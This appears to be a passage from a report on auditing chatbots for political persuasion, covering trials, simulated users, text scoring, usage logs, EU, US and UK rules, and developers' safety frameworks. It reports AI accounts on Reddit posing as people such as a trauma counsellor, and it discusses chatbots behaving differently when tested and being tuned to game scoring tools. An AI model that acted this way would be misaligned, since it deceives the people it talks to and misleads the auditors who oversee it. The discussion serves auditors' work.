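Suppose 10,000 residents ask a chatbot whether the city should end bus fares. Every answer gives one benefit and one drawback, and 6,000 answers give the benefit first. Each answer is fair by itself, since something has to come first. But if the chatbot chose the order at random, the benefit would nearly always come first in between 4,900 and 5,100 answers. A checker with only 100 answers, 60 of them starting with the benefit, would have much weaker evidence that the order wasn't random, because a random order would put the benefit first in 60 or more answers about 3% of the time.

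A slant can also lie in who gets which answer. The chatbot might mention the passenger survey to 80 per cent of people who say they drive but only 20 per cent of those who say they take the bus. A checker who reads one bus user's answer would at most notice that the survey was missing.

Counts like these don't show that the pattern is unfair. Perhaps free buses have more benefits than drawbacks, and a good answer should usually start with the benefits. An auditor needs something to compare the pattern with, such as the same model's answers to the opposite question, the previous version's answers, or the opinion changes in deliberative polls that DeliberationBench uses as its standard.

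Auditors have five main instruments:

| Instrument | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Changes in people's opinions | Paying participants | Small effects, and how often such conversations happen |
| Simulated users | What the AI writes to many kinds of user | Computing time | Whether a person would be persuaded |
| Text scoring | Persuasive wording | Almost nothing | Truth, omissions and effects on readers |
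| Predicted belief change | A model's guess at the change in opinion | One model query per conversation | Most of the variation between people |
| Usage logs | What people really ask and what the AI answers | Privacy protection and the developer's cooperation | Opinions that people never type |

### Trials with people

Only a trial with people measures persuasion directly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower fees that state colleges charge local students. The researchers measured how many percentage points the share of people on the chatbot's side rose, compared with a placebo group.

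In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots raised support for the lower college fees by 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment by Zhongren Chen and others, which used an older model, had found no such advantage. The comparison for the minimum wage is less reliable because a technical fault left the campaign video blank, so the researchers estimated its effect from the earlier experiment. They put it at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

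The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models under two kinds of instruction. One simply told the chatbot to persuade, and the other told it to do so with information. These are the effects in percentage points:

| Model | Both instructions combined | Told simply to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
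| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

An auditor who used only the simple instruction would have ranked GPT-5 as the most persuasive of the four, and one who used only the information instruction would have ranked it last. The estimates have wide margins of error, so the exact order in either column could be due to chance. But GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, also became less persuasive with the information instruction in the first experiment, although the same instruction had the largest effect of eight strategies in the *Science* study. A model's persuasiveness therefore depends on its instructions, and a test cannot certify a single level for it.

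All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the two policies, which Democrats tend to favour, than when they argued against them. For Claude, the effects were 26.2 and 11.8 points respectively. Each chatbot always argued against the participant's existing opinion, so only opponents heard arguments for the policies and only supporters heard arguments against them. The difference could reflect a political slant in the models, or opponents may have been easier to persuade. Researchers would have to choose the chatbot's side at random to distinguish between these explanations.

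Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Newer models came out soon after the first experiment began, so Chen and colleagues ran a second. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later that month, too late to include.

### How many people does a trial need?

The size of a trial depends mainly on the smallest effect it has to detect. A standard formula gives the number of people in each of two groups:

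n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ effect²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of trials in which there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the variance is 25², or 625, and detecting a 5-point effect requires 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 25 = 392 people per group. Detecting a 1-point effect requires 9,800 per group, 25 times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

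Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking for people's opinions both before and after the conversation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the earlier one accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the later one (0.8²), and only the remaining 36 per cent obscures the effect. The trial then needs about 141 people per group for a 5-point effect and 3,530 for a 1-point effect.

The saving may be smaller in conversations about everyday advice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found that the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, an auditor comparing the average change in two groups would need about 7,590 people in each to detect a 1-point effect.

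A 15-minute session costs £3 per participant at £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their least practised persuaders. Detecting a 5-point difference between a new version of a chatbot and the old one would take 282 people and about £850, while a 1-point difference would take 7,060 people and about £21,000. A company that updated its chatbot every two weeks would need about 184,000 participants a year to run the 1-point test on a single topic each time, at a cost of £550,000. Testing 50 topics separately would take more than 9 million sessions a year, and the tests would produce false alarms on two or three topics per update even if nothing had changed.

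Pooling the topics would remove the need for most of these people, but the pooled result might show no change if a model had become more persuasive for free buses and less persuasive for a new road. Measuring slant takes even more people. To find out whether an update has widened the gap between a model's success in arguing for one side and for the other by one point, an auditor needs four groups, each twice as large, or about 28,200 people in total.

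A large developer could pay for some of this, but few universities or charities could. For most updates, the realistic choice is a small trial that detects only large changes, with bigger trials for major releases or when a cheaper method turns up something odd. Passing the small trial must not count as proof of safety. With 141 people per group, it would miss a real 1-point effect about nine times in ten, and a result of exactly zero would still be compatible with an effect of up to 3.5 points in either direction. The covert effect in Kalla's eight-week experiment was probably under 1 point on this scale, so a small trial could easily miss the kind of influence ordinary use produces.

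### Replacing the people with simulated users

Human participants make trials expensive, so some researchers have a second language model play the user. Poungpeth and colleagues used this method to measure how often chatbots use persuasive techniques when they haven't been told to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, mental health, politics and general knowledge into opening questions. One model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts, while one of five models replied. For comparison, the researchers told the replying model to be persuasive in some of the 6,000 conversations they generated.

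Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of those five models, then used a list of 40 persuasive techniques to label up to three in each reply, including its own. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies and in 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 68.9 per cent of AI replies and 22.6 per cent of human comments.

A label that fits all but three replies barely helps to tell them apart. It would flag both a slanted answer and a plain explanation of why nicotine patches work, which the labelling instructions give as an example of a logical appeal. The instructions allowed Gemini to report that a reply used no techniques, but all three of their worked examples contained at least one. The difference from human comments may also be partly due to length, since a long reply has more room for a technique than a one-line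 comment.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts labelled 53 AI replies, and their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.85 across all labels together but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, probably because the experts agreed less about rare techniques. For 65 human comments, both figures were about 0.91. Gemini did worse than the experts, and only 58.3 per cent of the techniques it reported in AI replies had been marked by at least one of them.

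Individual techniques are more informative than the overall count. The share of replies in which the models encouraged users to reflect on their own reasons fell from about 21 per cent without instructions to persuade to 3.7 per cent with them. Framing, or presenting facts in a way that favours one conclusion, became 18 percentage points more common. An auditor could track these rates across versions of a chatbot and run a trial with people if encouragement to reflect fell sharply. The auditor would still need to check the cause, because the persuasive instructions in this study also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, which may have changed its style too.

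Auditors can also measure a simulated user's stated opinion before and after a conversation, which looks like an inexpensive substitute for a trial with people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared such simulations with people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They first had GPT-5 argue with human participants, who rated their belief after every message. About half of the participants barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot in the early messages and then partly returned to their original view.

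When language models played the listener with ordinary instructions, a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" (or false) swayed them more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation, repetition moved the simulated listener by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 0.01. Ranked alongside five leading models, the repetitive persuader came second with these listeners but last with another simulator, which stores a network of related beliefs as probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule.

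An auditor's choice of simulator can therefore decide which system looks most dangerous. The belief network seems the better of the two, since an AI judge rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 out of 100, compared with 80). But it was only slightly better than ordinary simulators at reproducing how particular people changed their minds, and someone has to build a new network for every proposition. Moore and colleagues had networks for only 27 propositions.

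### Scoring the text and predicting its effect

Counting persuasive wording takes less computation than simulating a listener. The *Persuasion Index*, by Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), groups 15 dimensions under Aristotle's appeals to reason, character and emotion. It uses word lists and simple rules to score 55 features, such as statistics, expressions of urgency and replies to an opponent. Most scores follow the formula 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 words or so. Two matches score 0.63 and eight score 0.98, so further repetition adds little.

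The index needs no language model once the lists exist, and anyone can trace a score to the words that produced it. In 86.2 per cent of 289 comparisons between two texts, people agreed with the index about which text showed a feature more strongly. The index works only in English, and it misses irony and anything else that depends on more than the surface of the text. The bus message also gets the same score for its 30 per cent whether the figure is true or invented.

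Persuasive wording is a poor guide to whether people change their minds. A simple model based on the index picked the argument that readers had found more convincing in 77.5 per cent of pairs in one dataset. Accuracy was 53.3 per cent on a dataset from Anthropic, in which researchers had measured people's opinions before and after they read an argument. The error rates that Gong and colleagues report imply that about a third of the readings in that dataset counted as persuasive, so always answering "not persuasive" would have been right about 67 per cent of the time. The index is more useful for describing style on a large scale, and could show, for example, that a chatbot uses more urgent language about one party's policies than about the other's.

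Shen and colleagues tested the link between wording and effect in conversations closer to ordinary use. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as loneliness or whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either helpful or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI. The researchers then scored the conversations on nine measures from existing tools for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A tool can therefore be good at detecting manipulative language but poor at identifying which conversations changed someone's mind.

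Shen and colleagues also gave four language models the transcripts and the participants' starting beliefs, and asked them to predict the final beliefs. The correlation between predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of 20 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. Adding participants' personality scores and other personal details made little difference for most models, so an auditor has little reason to collect such data for this purpose.

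In an audit of a million conversations, overestimates and underestimates for individuals cancel out in the average, but a consistent bias does not. Llama 3.1 overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average, and GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3. Either bias is large enough to hide a 1-point effect or create a false one. An auditor could still compare two versions of a chatbot if the bias were the same for both, but it may not be. Llama's predictions were less accurate when the chatbot's hidden aim was harmful, which is when an auditor would need them most.

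### What usage logs can add

None of these instruments measures how often people have the conversations being tested. Suppose an answer about bus fares moves a reader by 5 points, but only 2 per cent of a chatbot's users ask about them. The average change across all users is then 0.1 points. A developer's logs would show how often the subject comes up, which was also unclear in Kalla's experiment.

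Logs also contain details of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels, which an auditor doesn't need to read. The developer can run the auditor's software on its own computers and release only totals, such as how many answers about bus fares recommended free travel and how many mentioned the cost. It can withhold totals for very small groups and add a little random noise to the rest. If the noise typically changes a total by 10, a count of 40,000 is still accurate enough to use, and nobody can work out from it whether a particular resident's conversation is included.

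These protections make audits less reliable. If the developer withholds results for groups of fewer than 1,000 people, an auditor can't see a slant that affects a group of 400 night-shift workers. The software that sorts the conversations will also make mistakes, perhaps more in less common languages, and people will need to read some conversations, with users' consent, to correct them.

Logs can reveal small changes in what a chatbot writes because they contain so many answers. To detect a fall from 71 to 70 per cent in the share of answers that mention the passenger survey, an auditor needs about 33,000 answers from each version of the chatbot, according to the sample-size formula. A trial of that size would be expensive, but a widely used chatbot produces that many answers in ordinary use. If the developer first gives a new version to a random half of its users, the comparison is also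 randomised. It shows only what the two versions wrote, though, because few users come back to report that they have changed their minds about buses. A short survey of volunteers from each half could measure their opinions.

### Access, and systems that behave well under test

Outsiders can do some of this auditing without anyone's permission. With only ordinary paid access, an auditor can write the instructions and test what a model can do for an operator who wants to persuade. To audit the developer's own chatbot, the auditor needs its standard instructions and a version that stays the same until the trial ends. Getting results before an update is released to the public also requires early access to that update.

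Auditors can't simply trust the logs, because the developer controls them. An auditor could hold a few hundred conversations through ordinary accounts and check that they are counted in the totals. If they are missing, the logs are incomplete.

A system might also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. A developer could design a chatbot to change its behaviour during tests, or the chatbot could learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. Simulated users make tests easier to recognise, since a conversation that opens with a neat one-sentence question and always stays on topic doesn't look much like a real one. The best check is to compare test conversations with logged ones on the same topics. If the chatbot mentions the drawbacks of free buses in 90 per cent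 of tests and 50 per cent of real conversations, either real users ask different questions or the chatbot behaves differently because it is being tested.

Developers can also tune a system to score better on a test without improving the system. The word lists behind the *Persuasion Index* are public, and hedging words lower its score for authority. A developer could reduce that score by having its chatbot say "perhaps" more often, but the resident might trust the modest-sounding advice more. Moore and colleagues warn of the same danger with simulated listeners, which can reward the wrong strategies if they don't respond as people do. Trials are harder to game, but if a company knew that an auditor always used the minimum wage and college fees, it could make its chatbot unusually cautious on those two subjects. Auditors can limit this by keeping some topics secret and changing them often,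 although other researchers then can't repeat the test exactly until the topics become public.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran what would be the most realistic kind of trial, one whose subjects didn't know about it. Members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, more than 30 AI-run accounts joined in without disclosing that they were AI. *How Far Did They Go?* describes a system that wrote 16 replies to each post, had an AI judge choose one, and posted it after a random delay. In one version, another model guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

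404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the AI accounts posed as people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers told the models that users had given informed consent, which was false. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended, and they told members in April 2025.

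The researchers acknowledged that they had broken the forum's rules, but argued that the importance of studying AI persuasion justified it. This argument has some merit, because people who volunteer for a study may read more attentively and argue differently from people on a forum. But the forum's members had come to argue with other people, and some may have changed their minds out of respect for an invented experience. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts.

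The university's review did not prevent this. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding. The committee later gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks to have been minimal. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university planned stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such studies.

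The experiment also produced less evidence than you might expect from such a realistic setting. The Decoder reports that the personalised version had the highest success rate, 18 per cent, but the researchers decided not to publish their results. A delta is also a public gesture by someone who has asked for counterarguments, so the rate wouldn't carry over to people who haven't.

*How Far Did They Go?* analyses 1,532 of the AI comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. About 43 per cent claimed an identity for the writer, 46 per cent referred to the other person's identity, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. The AI comments relied more on outside sources and were more adversarial than human arguments on the forum. However, the archive doesn't record which model or which version of the experiment produced each comment, so nobody outside the team can use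 it to tell whether one model invented more identities than another, or whether the guesses about people's age and politics made the comments more persuasive. An auditor would have the same difficulty with logs that lacked these details.

Shen and colleagues show that researchers can study hidden influence with more care. Their participants agreed to take part in a study without knowing that the chatbot had a hidden aim, and the researchers told all of them about it at the end. The researchers also kept to mild subjects and avoided topics such as self-harm and illegal activity. Those limits protected the participants, but because of them the study may underestimate how far a manipulative chatbot could move someone desperate for help.

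## What do laws and developers' own policies require?

As of December 2026, no major rule in the European Union, the United States or Britain clearly requires an outsider to check whether a chatbot's reasons are true, complete or sincere. The EU bans some manipulative techniques and expects the developers of the most capable models to assess how well those models could manipulate people. Most other rules deal with disclosure or with dangers such as cyberattacks.

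| Rule or body | What it covers | Who tests | Are results public? | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Regulators, after release | Not routinely | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Regulators, after release | Not routinely | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
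| EU code of practice | A model's capacity for harmful manipulation | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Sometimes, in summary | More safeguards before release |
| EU political advertising rules | Who paid for an advert and how they targeted it | Media and data protection regulators | Each advert carries a notice | Fines |
| White House accord | Companies' safety controls | The company and an auditor it works with | No requirement to publish | No legal penalty |
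| UK AI Security Institute | What models can do, including persuasion | The institute | Often, as research papers | No legal penalty |

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans a short list of practices outright, including subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has applied since February 2025.

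A system breaks this rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

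The bus company's chatbot might well meet the first condition, since it hides who is behind it and leaves out the passenger survey. The third condition requires comparing what people did with what they would have done otherwise. A randomised trial could show that the chatbot changed some votes in a group, but not whether it changed this resident's vote. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Some residents would lose out if the city spent its money on free buses, but it is hard to call a vote for a lawful and fairly ordinary policy significant harm. A chatbot that tricked a pensioner out of her savings would be a much clearer case.

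The Future of Privacy Forum says that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters because a developer can reward a model for persuading people without asking it to deceive them. However, the word "purposefully" fits awkwardly with that reading, and regulators will probably have to bring some cases before anyone knows how far the ban extends.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. For example, adverts tailored to a user's preferences aren't manipulative in themselves. The Act's ban on manipulation depends on the technique used and the harm caused, so a system can give poor reasons for a conclusion without breaching it.

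Regulators also don't test systems for manipulation before release. They need a complaint or some other ground for suspicion. The people best placed to complain are the listeners, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, listeners could hardly tell when an AI was making things up. The ban would be easier to enforce if a company's instructions to its chatbot had leaked than if the chatbot had learned to mislead without being told to.

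### Labels on chatbots and political adverts

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires labels on deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial pictures, recordings or videos.

This is probably the least useful thing to tell a chatbot's user. In the British disclosure experiment, a label of this kind didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, but showing people the chatbot's instructions did. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to reveal those instructions.

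Political parties seldom label AI content voluntarily. The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) covers posts by Dutch parties before the March 2026 municipal elections. Researchers found 192 posts with AI-generated visuals in the first ten days of monitoring, and overall 90 per cent of the AI-generated campaign content had no label. The EU labelling duty hadn't started, so the missing labels didn't breach it, but researchers can use the figure as a baseline for judging whether the duty changes anything.

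Since 10 October 2025, the EU's rules on political advertising have required each advert to carry a label and a transparency statement that names whoever paid for the advert. The rules also limit the use of personal data to choose who sees it.

The Netherlands has held two elections under these rules, and its interior ministry's *Reactie op adviezen aan BZK over de gemeenteraadsverkiezing op 18 maart 2026* (2026) describes how the rules worked. Advertisers labelled much of the political advertising in the municipal elections, but the media regulator found that labels often didn't meet the requirements and that some adverts had no transparency statement. Parties and businesses complained that the rules were complicated.

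Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded to the rules by refusing all paid political adverts, though the ministry stresses that the rules did not require this. Researchers at the Dutch foundation Justice for Prosperity still found political adverts on several large platforms. The data protection authority sent warning letters to parties whose online adverts broke the rules, but Dutch regulators could do little about the platforms, because under the regulation an international company answers to the country where it has its main EU office. For many of the big platforms, that country is Ireland.

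The bus company might have to follow these rules if it paid to promote free fares before a city referendum. The resident would then see from a label who was behind the message, but still wouldn't see the missing survey, since nobody checks whether a labelled advert is fair.

It is also unclear whether a reply in a private chat counts as an advert. The question is becoming more practical because OpenAI has been testing adverts in ChatGPT, as Erikson (2026) points out in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. She worries that chatbots could work sponsored political content into their answers, and suggests requiring online platforms, including chatbots, to show users when and how an advertiser targeted them.

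### Manipulation in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, sets out how to fulfil them. The Commission calls the code a voluntary tool for showing compliance, but the duties are compulsory. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to find another way to satisfy the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

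Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It is concerned with the manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions.

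According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the developer writes scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. One scenario might be a foreign government using the model to talk to millions of voters before an election. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the developer sends the AI Office a report on all this before the model goes on the market.

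Under the code, developers should also bring in independent evaluators in most cases. One exception is when a new model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe. Of all these rules, the code comes closest to requiring outside testing of persuasion.

But the tests measure what a model could do to a population, which has little to do with whether its reasons are good. A slanted answer about one city's buses is far below the scale the code covers. Evaluators can also only guess what instructions operators will write later. The public may see only a summary of the results.

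The code's system for reporting accidents is even less suited to persuasion. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP. People usually notice an accident such as a power station failure, but a chatbot could mislead 20,000 people about a transport policy without anyone ever discovering it.

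### Audits in Illinois and California, and the White House accord

American rules deal more with auditing than European ones do, and less with persuasion. Illinois's SB 315 provides for safety audits, while California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the auditors. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the new California laws as creating a process to validate AI auditors. It links the wave of state laws to worries about increasingly powerful models, especially after AI agents took part in cyber breaches.

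A safety audit designed to address cyber breaches may not examine what a chatbot tells people about politics. Auditors might examine persuasion if they hold each developer to its own published safety plan, but coverage would then vary by company. California's approach of validating auditors could help someone who wants a persuasion audit find a competent auditor, but it doesn't by itself require a chatbot company to hire one or let one examine the chatbot's answers.

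At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to do four things:

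- monitor its models during training and use
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not mention persuasion or manipulation. The companies agreed to monitor their models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The word "like" allows for other areas, so a company could include persuasion. However, the auditor's job is to check whether the company's controls work as intended, so the auditor has nothing to examine if the company has no control against one-sided arguments.

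The accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies' audits may be hard to compare. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The audit reports go to the board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

An executive order from earlier in the year has a similar focus. It lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2026). In October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent third-party evaluation. The accord's signatories said only that it might make sense to turn their promises into law over time.

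### What the UK AI Security Institute can do

The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested AI persuasion more thoroughly than any other body, is a research organisation within the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, so it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It tests models before release only with the developers' agreement.

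Its researchers took part in the *Science* study and in the experiments with champion debaters, so the public can read how persuasive and accurate the tested models were. A European regulator would not get either piece of information by applying Article 50.

Researchers can do much of their work on persuasion without legal powers, because it requires only ordinary paid access to a released model. But a company whose model did badly could choose not to change anything.

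### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise

The largest developers say in their own safety frameworks which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The three best-known frameworks treat persuasion differently.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI published its risk ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a medium risk, only just above low. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked under the framework.

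In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through the rules it trains its models to follow, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The GPT-5 system card, released that August, reported on sycophancy and deception but gave no persuasion rating.

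There is a reasonable case for this decision. Persuasion rarely causes deaths, its effects seem to be small in ordinary use, and a correction can undo a false belief, while the release of an engineered virus is harder to reverse.

The replacement measures serve a different purpose, though. A ban on campaigning lets OpenAI act against a customer who breaks it, if OpenAI notices. But outsiders can't learn from the ban how persuasive the next model is, or whether it argues for falsehoods as persuasively as for truths. When OpenAI dropped the rating, it also stopped publishing results that outsiders could have used to compare successive models. This happened a few months before Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments with debaters.

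OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice later in 2025. The code makes harmful manipulation one of the four risks a developer must assess, so OpenAI has to examine for European regulators a risk it had stopped tracking under its own framework. This shows how a law can add to a voluntary policy, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. It said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments come from that line of research. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

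Gemini 3 Pro could still mislead people despite that conclusion, and it readily complied when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories. Google's threshold concerns severe harm on a large scale, so a model can stay below it and still give bad advice.

In a footnote to the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said that the ability wasn't yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. The policy's formal thresholds concerned weapons and AI systems that could do AI research. Anthropic's reason for leaving persuasion out is different from OpenAI's, and it could stop applying as researchers learn more. Since 2024, they have learned a good deal about persuasion from the experiments with debaters, canvassers and petitions.

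Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested their models for political slant, which is closer to checking reasons than a persuasion rating is. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as the best case for a policy and the best case against it. An AI judge decides whether the model handled both equally well. The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89 per cent for GPT-5. A model that wrote in favour of free buses but refused to write about the passenger survey would fail this test, though one that invented statistics for both sides might pass.

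OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people aren't asking about politics. If a chatbot sends a billion replies a day, 0.01 per cent is 100,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own test, ran it and announced the result, so these are internal checks, though outsiders can repeat Anthropic's because the company released its materials.

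### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Some people ask chatbots which party to vote for. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before the parliamentary election of October 2025, according to Erikson, and nearly 5 per cent of British voters said they had done so before the local elections of May 2026. In a Dutch survey reported by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, only 5.9 per cent of people aged 55 and over said they were likely to.

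The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match people's opinions to party positions (*AP warns*, 2025). The four included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent. If the test voters had been spread evenly over 15 parties, these two would have come first about 13 per cent of the time (2 ÷ 15). Even a sample that matched the election result, in which they won 46 of the 150 seats, would have given about 31 per cent. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the test voter's opinions matched theirs exactly.

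That last result is the strongest evidence of a fault because it doesn't depend on how the test voters were chosen. A voter who agrees with the Christian Democrats on everything should hear about that party. The test also found a fault that no single conversation would reveal, since a voter who gets the PVV as her answer can't know that most of the others got either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA.

The authority repeated its test before the municipal elections of March 2026. Erikson reports that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, which she attributes to the chatbots having little information about local parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a similar problem in Denmark, where all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when researchers gave them a candidate quiz from 2022.

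Voters could also use websites built to recommend a party. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude. Local media reported that sites like it recommended parties that didn't exist. Keus.nl's creator took the site offline, saying it had been an interesting experiment but had too many flaws.

In March 2026 the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told a member of parliament that no Dutch authority could act against such sites. He wrote in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026) that the government had stayed out of voting aids because it should be neutral in elections, and that chatbots' answers stay unreliable even when developers give the model very strict instructions. According to the ministry's memo *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026), the data protection authority had run its tests as the national coordinator for AI supervision,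 a role that let it warn voters but not order anyone to change a chatbot.

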